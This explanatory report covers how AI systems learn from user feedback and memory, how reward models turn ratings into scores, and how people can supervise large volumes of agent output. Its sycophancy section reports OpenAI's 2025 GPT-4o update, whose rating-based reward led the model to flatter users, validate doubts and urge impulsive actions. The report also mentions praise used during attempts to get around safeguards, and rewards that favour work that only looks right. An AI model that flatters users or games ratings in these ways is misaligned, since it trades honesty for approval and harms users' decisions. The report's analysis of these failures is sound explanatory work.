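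In ordinary chats, people mostly give feedback in their next message. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, using categories from earlier research. A dissatisfied user may rephrase the request, say the answer is wrong, explain how to correct it, or ask for something the answer left out. More than half of the later messages in longer conversations contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

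Companies can't easily collect this feedback automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained any. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In one of their two collections of conversations, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safeguards. These users praised the model to encourage it, so training on that praise would reward the wrong behaviour.

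People who use coding agents leave a different kind of evidence, since someone can check later whether they kept the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, measure this as

code survival = lines still present in the final version ÷ lines the agent added or changed

They had about 150,000 pieces of work from real use, each running from a user's request to the agent's finished result, but could calculate survival for only 4% of them. When a user's next message asked the agent to remove or reverse something, the chance of success on this measure was 13 percentage points lower. However, survival can show that somebody deleted the code but, like an edit, it doesn't show why.

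### Four ways for designers to object

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, September 2025) directly compared several forms of feedback. In the study, 21 professional designers at Apple responded to web pages that a language model had designed. The model made 32 versions of each page, and software kept the eight it scored highest, so the designers saw few obvious failures.

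Each designer used four methods, in random order, for ten and a half minutes each. Ranking meant picking the better of two pages, and commenting meant typing a list of criticisms. For sketching, they drew boxes or points on a picture of the page and attached a comment to each. For revising, they opened the page in a design program and fixed it themselves.

The researchers then turned each kind of feedback into pairs with a better and a worse page. A ranking was already such a pair, and a revision gave a page before and after the designer's changes. For comments and sketches, a language model tried to change the page to address the criticisms, and the new page counted as the better one. Six members of the research team chose the page they preferred in each of a sample of pairs, without knowing which was supposed to be better. The researchers used each set of pairs to train a separate version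 of the original model.

| Form of feedback | Responses collected | Researchers chose the same page | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of the six models compared |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best of the six |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

Each of the four rows represents about 3.7 hours of designers' time. Ranking produced over 16 times as many responses as revising, but the resulting model was worse. Wu and colleagues think sketches did best because there were nearly three times as many sketches as revisions, which made up for the sketches' lower agreement.

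The agreement rates don't compare the methods fairly. A revised page is a deliberate improvement on the page beside it, so an observer should usually prefer it. The two pages in a ranked pair had both passed the same filter, and may have had no clear winner. The 49.2% agreement, which is no better than chance, may therefore reflect the pairs as much as the ranking. But users typically see close pairs too when a chat assistant offers two answers and asks which is better.

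The model results come from 405 comparisons by the same six researchers, or about 27 for each pair of models. The judges didn't know which model had made which page. In a second round, training based on the 181 sketches also improved two other models, and the judges preferred one of these to GPT-5. However, all the improved models came from the Qwen family.

Sketching probably works well because pointing at something takes fewer words than describing it. Comments attached to a box averaged 42 characters, compared with 87 for free-standing comments. Designers also made more of the attached comments per page (2.7 against 1.9), and these were more specific, such as "make this text larger" instead of a complaint about poor information hierarchy. The buyer can do the same by highlighting the pallet charge and writing "exact amount from the quotation".

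### Turning edits into written preferences

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way for an assistant to learn from the edits people already make to its drafts, without retraining the model. The system, CIPHER, compares its draft with the user's edited version and uses a language model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores this preference with a numerical summary of the document it was working on. For a new document, it looks up the most similar earlier ones, usually five, combines their preferences and adds the result to its instructions. If the user changes little or nothing, it keeps the preference it used for that draft.

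Storing the situation with the preference stops a rule from becoming too broad, and the experiments included a version without it. GPT-4 played a user who edited summaries of five types of document and emails of four types. The user had a different hidden preference for each type, and the system was never told which type it had. The experiments counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents, and a lower count was better.

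| What the assistant learned | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, from early edits only | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, updated continually | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences matched to similar documents (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference each time, for comparison | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, using one preference for everything was worse than learning nothing, and the continually updated version caused 20% more editing. A user who wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a story for children's news got a mixture of the two and had to undo it. A general preference helped with emails, perhaps because the four styles had more in common. CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and 73% for emails.

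It still got many preferences wrong. In the best version for summaries, the preference it used was closest to the correct one only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the notes also seem to have picked up pieces of others. The simulated user wanted movie reviews in a direct question-and-answer style, but near the end the system's note was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". "Whimsical" had appeared earlier in its notes on scientific abstracts, which the user wanted as tweets with emojis.

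A person can read a written preference and correct it, for example by crossing out "whimsical". The experiments don't show whether people would do this, because the users were simulated. Three people did edit some of the finished summaries, but they were following preferences that Gao and colleagues had assigned, not their own. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the assistant knew the true preference.

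The buyer's edit from €1,500 to €1,462 would be hard for such a system to interpret correctly. A language model asked to explain it might well write "prefers exact figures", because it would have no information about the phone call. An assistant that treats approvals as preferences makes much the same mistake.

### When an agent rewrites its own memory

An agent that saves a note after every correction soon has too many notes. Some repeat each other, some conflict, and others are out of date. Developers have therefore started using a model to consolidate the notes between sessions.

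Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how this works in Claude Managed Agents. A "dream" reads the existing memory together with the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new memory that merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds patterns from the transcripts. This takes a few minutes to a few hours. The old memory stays as it was, so a developer can compare the two and throw the new one away.

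The developer can also tell the model what to look for. The buyer's company might write, "Keep the conditions attached to every rule." Telling the model to change one particular sentence usually has no effect, so the developer has to make small corrections directly in the new memory.

Dreaming can update memory automatically or wait for approval, Anthropic said when it launched the feature in May 2026. It can also look for preferences that a team shares. This is useful if everyone wants prices without tax, but it could also apply one buyer's dislike of rounding to the whole company. According to Anthropic, Harvey, which uses agents for legal work, found in its own tests that their completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming.

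Consolidation can also do harm. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles with no memory. It then received the correct solutions one puzzle at a time and updated its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle.

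The starting score of 100% exaggerates the fall somewhat, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved. When they ran a larger test on 33 puzzles ten times, average accuracy still dropped 20 percentage points, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation.

Many of the damaged lessons had lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, agents went wrong when they applied lessons from moving objects to tasks where they had to clean the object first. In a simulated shop, an agent following one remembered routine kept clicking through pages of results when it should have pressed "Buy Now". Deleting that entry raised its success rate. The note "doesn't want figures rounded" is similarly wrong as a general rule, because it was accurate only about one afternoon.

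To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do to its memory:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones, but not change them | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

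Rewriting seems especially risky, because each version starts from the mistakes in the last one. Better models still have the problem. When four recent models managed their own memories, all improved at first and then got worse. After 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it would have without memory (48% against 40%), but GPT-5.5 did worse (68% against 78%).

These tasks had known answers, and a preference about rounding is simpler than a puzzle. Original examples also accumulate, so agents will need some way to condense them. But keeping the buyer's original message beside the lesson is easy, and anyone could then see that "these figures" meant quoted prices.

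Some products let developers trace a lesson back to its source. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as ordinary files with a log of which agent and session changed them. Developers can restore an earlier version and give agents read-only access to a company-wide memory.

ChatGPT's users have less detailed control. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has assembled memories from past conversations in the background and shown them on a summary page. OpenAI says users can correct or dismiss details there. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers.

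According to OpenAI, the "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. ChatGPT may also list sources under an answer, such as a past chat or a saved memory that influenced it, though the list can be incomplete. If the buyer wonders why a travel time has two decimal places, they can check this list.

Not everyone likes having a model summarise their preferences. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user, who had used individual saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", describes the change as really disruptive. When a rule's exact wording matters, a standing instruction the user writes is safer than one a model may later merge with something else.

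### How training uses a choice between two outputs

To train a model on preferences, a company can show people two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. It then needs to turn these choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

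P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters, and equal scores give 50%.

Suppose a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output, scores the supplier report with exact figures at 1.2 and the rounded one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person will choose the exact report is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 69%. The buyer does choose it. Training then moves the two scores apart, and the gap grows more when the predicted probability of that choice was lower. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.5 × (1 − 0.69) = 0.155, so the exact report's score rises to 1.355 and the other falls to 0.245. The predicted probability is now 75%.

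A real reward model calculates scores from the text, so adjusting the score of one report also changes the scores of similar reports. This lets a few thousand choices improve answers to millions of requests. But a preference can also spread too far, because the buyer's choice doesn't show whether they preferred the report for its exact figures or because it was shorter. A large number of comparisons can separate the two explanations, unless reports with exact figures are nearly always shorter.

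The company then trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. If 70% of people prefer exact figures and 30% prefer rounded ones, exact figures will score higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. A model trained to get the highest score will tend to give everybody exact figures, including the 30% who prefer rounded ones. Wang and colleagues note that people may rate work on a surface impression or before anyone has found its bugs, so training on ratings can also reward work that only looks right.

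### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

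The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Reversing the change required replacing the model for everyone, at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

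The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen even when people prefer flattery only some of the time. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the split is 60% to 40% and the scores stay the same, the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

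OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and the other changes, including those to memory and to how recent the data was, may each have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may give a compliment a thumbs-up and regret the decision it encouraged only after the rating is in the data.

The checks before release had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later described that decision as the wrong call. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems of this kind block a release even when the metrics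 look good.

A reward can affect a model's behaviour beyond the situation it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT had offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in its other responses.

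The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy personality, yet goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it had reused the model's own outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, as examples for further training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI could no longer easily remove the habit from the model, so it suppressed it with a standing instruction in Codex that told GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning such creatures.

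### Where a rating goes

Users can control some of this, although the settings for memory and training are separate. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that the company may train on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Turning it off doesn't stop ChatGPT from remembering things about the user. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats and ChatGPT creates no memories from them, though the company may keep them for up to 30 days for safety reasons.

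According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if someone rates an answer with the thumbs buttons, even if they have opted out of training. It doesn't train on customers' data on business plans by default.

Anthropic lets people on its personal plans choose whether to allow training. It says it keeps conversations for five years if they do and 30 days if they don't. Ratings follow separate rules. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic separates the conversation from the user's identity and may use it for training. It makes a similar exception for feedback on its commercial products, so one employee's click can allow training on a conversation that the company's contract would otherwise protect.

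Deleting a conversation does not always remove it from a company's models or records. Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but they remain in models it has already trained and in training runs that have started. Under the March 2025 rules for its Gemini assistant, Google could keep conversations that human reviewers had seen, along with any related feedback, for up to three years, even after the user deleted their activity (Google, 2025). Google's October 2026 privacy page lists separate settings for keeping activity and for the memory summary (Google, 2026).

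If the buyer pasted the three quotations into the chat, pressing thumbs-down to complain about €38 on a rounded pallet charge could send Anthropic all three suppliers' confidential prices. Anthropic leaves out the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, but it includes anything the user has copied into the conversation. Typing "use the exact amounts from the quotations" takes a few seconds longer, but it corrects the report the buyer needs today and doesn't override their choice about training.

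## Supervising more work than anyone can read

The buyer could settle the pallet charge with a phone call because there was only one report to check. Suppose a few months later the buyer also has agents comparing suppliers of flour, jars and cleaning services, answering routine emails and filing invoices. None of this is harder to check than the first report, but there is far more of it, and the buyer has no more time to check it.

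Employees at Anthropic already work like this. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company using agent logs, surveys, calendars, hiring records and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In these sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week.

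### How Anthropic got these figures

Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted agents' and employees' hours. They counted agents' hours by adding up the running time of sessions that employees had started themselves, leaving out any wait of more than 30 minutes. They included the time of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, so ten subagents working for an hour add ten hours to the total. They calculated employees' hours by multiplying the number of staff by 40 hours a week. If people at Anthropic work 50 hours a week, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8. However, the ratio leaves out agents that run without anyone steering them, and including them would raise it.

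The researchers estimated reading time from the number of tokens the agents produced, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for four groups of staff.

| Group | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
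| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading it all would take 424 hours, and a week has only 168, so the engineers couldn't do it. They don't need to, because much of what an agent writes doesn't help anyone check its work. In the web tasks described earlier, a reader needed about a quarter of the agent's steps to check the answer. But reading a quarter of the engineers' material would still take about 106 hours, and checking a figure against its source takes longer than reading it.

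The study estimated the share of sessions spent managing agents, which it calls "meta-work", by having an automated classifier read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. The classifier counted chats in which someone was writing instructions for agents, planning or reviewing other agents' work, or building tools to monitor them. One line gives a classifier little information, and the share of sessions may differ from the share of working time. Employees' own descriptions are consistent with the classifier's results, though. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that when Anthropic asked staff in April how AI had changed their daily work, 20% of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claude.

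The 80% figure is the hardest to interpret. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a share of elapsed session time. If an agent works for two hours, asks a question at six in the evening and gets an answer at nine the next morning, it has been idle for 88% of the session. If the figure includes such gaps, part of it is just time when people were away from work. Someone running five agents will also keep some of them waiting while answering the others. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. For example, if nobody needs the boxes before December, the buyer's finished report can wait until after lunch without causing a problem.

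### One company studying itself

Anthropic sells the agents it studied and hasn't released the underlying data. In discussing an earlier study, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, where one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, so a food company shouldn't expect the same ratios.

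The claim that human attention is now the bottleneck makes the product look good, since it implies that agents could do much more if people kept up. But agents may cause some of the waiting themselves. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, retells how agents kept sending requests for company T-shirts and mugs to an employee whose job had long since changed, because an old document still listed that person's name. Correcting the document would have solved the problem, whereas answering faster would not have helped.

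The study provides some evidence that the unread work isn't obviously worse. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that engineers removed or reverted code written by agents no more often than code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the project. This is a fairer comparison than one between different engineers. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, so some faults will remain if nobody reads the code.

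### The burden of checking

Verification burden is the time and mental effort a person spends checking AI work for which they remain responsible. In November 2026, Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described it as "the cognitive cost of trying to regain authority" over work that a person has partly handed to a system (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*).

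Feigh argues that checking work is a different kind of task from producing it. Someone writing a presentation usually knows when it is good enough to stop, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. The checker therefore has to decide what to check, how, and when to stop looking. The buyer can match every price in a report to a quotation and still wonder whether the agent overlooked a fourth supplier.

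Wilkins links the idea to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. The article also cites an analysis in which workers who checked AI output before passing it on spent more time on their work than people who didn't use AI. Checking may not have caused the difference, because people who check carefully may also have more demanding jobs. Depending on the task, checking can be a real burden and still take less time than doing the work would have, so Wilkins's conclusion that AI is simply more trouble than it is worth is too broad.

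### When delegation saves time

Delegating a task saves time if

time to specify + time to check + expected time to repair < time to do the work yourself

The expected time to repair is the chance that the work needs repair multiplied by how long the repair takes. Here are two of the buyer's tasks, with made-up but plausible times in minutes:

| | Comparing three suppliers | Writing to a supplier who has delivered late twice |
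|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 15 | 10 |
| Checking | 25 | 5 |
| Repairing | 40% × 30 = 12 | 80% × 10 = 8 |
| Total with an agent | 52 | 23 |
| Doing it by hand | 180 | 20 |
| Saved | 128 | −3 |

The comparison is worth delegating because most of the work is finding and arranging figures, and checking them only means looking up a dozen numbers in the quotations. The email takes three minutes longer with an agent. Most of the work is deciding what to say to a supplier the company is annoyed with but needs, and the buyer still has to do that to brief the agent. The draft will then probably have the wrong tone.

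The supplier comparison would not be worth delegating if the supervisor had to find every price again to check it. It makes sense to require a page number beside every figure because that shortens the checking, which is often the most time-consuming part of delegating work.

In *Botsitting*, the blogger rawveg describes a task that used to take 20 minutes and now takes five minutes of generation and 15 of checking and correction, so the total is unchanged. Software that records only the five minutes would report a large saving where there is none. However, the inequality counts only the person's time. If the buyer can do something useful during the five minutes of generation, delegation saves up to five minutes, minus the time it takes to write the request.

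The easiest way to make delegation look efficient is to skip the checking. In this example, the supplier comparison would then take the buyer 15 minutes instead of 52, but it would still be wrong 40% of the time. The damage would come later, perhaps as an order at the wrong price, and the time recorded for the comparison would not reflect it.

Some delegated work wouldn't have been done at all without AI. In an earlier survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that this was true of 27% of the work they did with Claude's help. For such work, the time it would take by hand doesn't show how much time was saved. The buyer would never spend three hours comparing suppliers of cleaning cloths, so delegating this is worthwhile only if cheaper cloths are worth 52 minutes of the buyer's time.

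### Passing the checking to colleagues

The inequality can hold for the buyer but not for the company, because the buyer can send work on without checking it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) reported on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. A Chinese article about the findings, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), describes "Claude grenades", people's name for long AI-generated texts that colleagues have to decipher. Some heavy users handed their IT team seven pages of generated instructions. Others had Claude write emails to the whole company, until a colleague replied refusing to read them.

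At about 500 words a page, seven pages take 14 minutes to read at the speed Anthropic's researchers assumed. If ten people in IT read them, they spend two hours and 20 minutes in total, not counting the time it takes to work out what the sender wants. If Claude saved the sender an hour, the company has lost a net 80 minutes. If the sender had spent 20 minutes cutting the text to one page, the team could have read it in a combined 20 minutes.

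Colleagues can also inherit mistakes. A chief investment officer in the interviews discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. When employees without technical training build software with AI, somebody has to keep maintaining it. The operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up the idea after doing the sums.

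These interviews can't show how common such problems are, and all the companies were Anthropic's customers. But the stories are unflattering to Claude, so Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate them. Huxiu also reports that of the clear benefits from using AI, 55% were higher output for the company, 19% were lower costs and only 7% went directly to employees. So the time AI saves seems to go mostly into producing more work, which somebody then has to check.

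### Reading by consequence

The buyer can't read everything, so they have to decide what to read first. A rough guide is how much loss a check is likely to prevent:

loss avoided = chance of a fault × chance that the reviewer notices it × loss if nobody catches it

Dividing this by the time the check takes gives an order of priority. Suppose the buyer notices four faults in five and has these pieces of work waiting:

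| Work waiting for review | Chance of a fault | Loss if nobody catches it | Minutes to check | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order for boxes that the company can't cancel | 5% | €6,000 | 20 | €12.00 |
| An email to a new supplier | 10% | €500 | 5 | €8.00 |
| A draft comparison of cleaning firms | 30% | €100 | 30 | €0.80 |
| A tidied copy of the invoice folder | 30% | €10 | 15 | €0.16 |

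The order comes first although it is the least likely to contain a fault. The folder comes last because the originals still exist and the buyer can throw the copy away, so a fault there is reversible and the loss is smaller. The percentages are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change which comes first, because the loss from the order is 600 times the loss from the folder.

Fortin recommends writing a short list of actions that always need a person: sending anything outside the team, merging changes into the main version of the code, deleting data and spending money. The article appears on the blog of Kin, which sells software for handling agents' requests, but the list is free to adopt and sensible, because all four actions are hard to undo or immediately affect other people.

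Work that the buyer decided not to check can become a higher priority later. The comparison of cleaning firms is harmless while it is a draft, but a wrong price could cost thousands of euros once the buyer signs a two-year contract based on it, so the buyer should check it just before signing. The buyer should also look for small files that a lot of other work depends on. One wrong figure in a shared price list could introduce an error into every comparison that uses it.

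### What a random sample can do

For the large pile of low-stakes work, the buyer can read a few pieces chosen at random. Suppose the agents write 200 documents in a month, 10 of them are faulty, and the buyer reads 20. The chance that all ten faulty documents are among the 180 unread ones is

(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × … × (171 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.34

The buyer therefore has about a 66% chance of coming across at least one faulty document. To raise this to 95%, they would have to read 51 documents.

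That is quite good for a tenth of the reading, but on average the sample contains only one of the ten faulty documents, and the other nine go unread. The chance is also 66% only if the buyer recognises every fault in the sample. People in the third Microsoft study described earlier caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. If the buyer caught faults at that rate, the chance of noticing any in the sample would be about 43%.

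A sample is more useful for estimating how often an agent goes wrong. One fault in 20 documents suggests a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. If the buyer reads 20 documents a month for ten months and finds ten faults in total, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to between 2.4% and 9%. The buyer has to start counting again if the agent's model or instructions change, because its error rate may change too.

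A reliable rate lets the buyer replace the guesses in the earlier calculations. They might find that supplier comparisons need repair 10% of the time, not 40%, or that one supplier's invoices cause most of the problems and need a clearer instruction.

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many documents the buyer reads, but the share of faulty documents they catch depends on the share they read. If the agents wrote 20,000 documents and the buyer read 200, the estimate would be about as precise as in the ten-month example, but roughly 99% of the faulty documents would go unread.

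This is why sampling can't protect a single important item. If the order for boxes is one of the 200 documents, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it, and the buyer would have to read 190 for a 95% chance. It is much easier to take the order out and read it. The same applies to anything else on the list of actions that always need a person, and the buyer can sample the rest.

The sample has to be random. If the buyer reads only the shortest documents or the ones at the top of the folder, the estimate may be wrong about the rest.

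### Letting software sort the pile

Automated triage means having software decide which work a person should look at. Some of Anthropic's employees have built an agent that sorts requests from other agents. A grader can do the same for finished documents.

Suppose a grader flags 70% of faulty documents and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Out of the same 200 documents, it would flag seven of the ten faulty ones and 19 of the 190 good ones. Triage would then be a far better use of the buyer's time than random sampling, because the 26 flagged documents would include seven faulty ones, while a random sample of 26 would include 1.3 on average.

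The remaining three faults are among the 174 unflagged documents, which the buyer now has a reason to trust. They may also be the hardest to find, since a grader tends to overlook mistakes that the agent would make too. The buyer should still read a few unflagged documents at random. A sample of 20 would include at least one of the three faults only about 31% of the time, but samples taken over several months would show whether the grader was missing more than expected. Reading only the flagged documents would make the agent look worse than it is, because 27% of them are faulty, compared with 5% of all the documents.

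Agents can do some of the sorting by asking for help when they are unsure. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic wants to train models to recognise their own uncertainty, and argues that requiring a person to approve every action adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. Asking for help wouldn't catch errors like the rounded pallet charge, because the agent had no doubts about it.

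Agents are also bad at judging what is urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who raise the alarm in the same way whether they need a juice box opened or are bleeding. Hochstein links the problem to an old finding about automation, that to work well with people, a machine needs some model of what they are trying to do at the moment. The buyer's agent has no such model, so it interrupts the buyer's phone negotiation over the box contract to ask about the name of a folder. Until agents improve, the buyer has to tell them which kinds of question justify an interruption.

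### Reading in batches

Batching means collecting work and reviewing it at set times. Fortin suggests answering questions as they arrive if they block an agent, but reading finished work only once or twice a day. One developer mentioned in the article batches even the blocking questions, reading them in a single summary between 8:00 and 8:30 each morning.

Batching saves time by reducing interruptions. If 12 documents take ten minutes each to check, and the buyer needs five minutes to get back into other work after each interruption, reading them as they arrive takes three hours. Reading them in two batches takes two hours and ten minutes. But people's attention tends to fade over many approvals, so the buyer could put the most consequential items at the start of a long batch.

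Batching also makes agents wait longer, so a company that tried to reduce Anthropic's 80% would discourage batching, which is a sensible habit. The delay matters only when somebody needs the result sooner.

The way an agent asks a question also affects how long it takes to answer. Fortin's illustrative estimate is that a question takes ten minutes if the person has to open three tabs, and ten seconds if it lists the options and the agent's recommendation. But someone who answers in ten seconds may just be repeating the recommendation, which is fine for naming a folder, but a buyer choosing a supplier should open the tabs first.

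None of these methods helps for long if the agents produce work that needs a person's review faster than the person can check it. If 14 such documents arrive each day and the buyer can check ten properly, the queue grows by 20 in a five-day week. Fortin advises starting no new work until the queue has cleared. The buyer could begin by cancelling the comparison of cleaning cloths, which nobody would have made by hand.

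## What reviewers need: skill, motivation, authority and legal duties

With a shorter queue, the buyer has time to check each document properly, but the checking is worthwhile only if it improves the documents. A reviewer can make work worse by changing things that were right, and in many experiments a person helped by an AI system has done worse than the system alone.

### When adding a person improves the result

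Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. To compare tasks with different kinds of scores, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

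People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is the relevant one for a company that could leave the whole job to either the person or the AI.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team used the same experimental design for several tasks, including these two:

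| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

A little arithmetic shows why a good AI system is hard to improve on. Let *a* be the share of answers the AI gets right, *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. Then

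accuracy after review = a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

Review raises accuracy only if c ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the reviewer has to correct wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be above 19, so a reviewer who spoils only 2% of the right answers must correct more than 38% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. Every error counts equally towards accuracy, however, so a reviewer who spoils a few trivial details but stops one ruinous order is still worth having, even if accuracy falls.

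The type of task mattered too. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On tasks such as writing or making images, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not reliably different from zero. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person had the last word. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the job.

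Most of those AI systems were older than today's chat assistants. A newer analysis by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers collected by October 2026. The pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI's own performance, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models that companies have since replaced.

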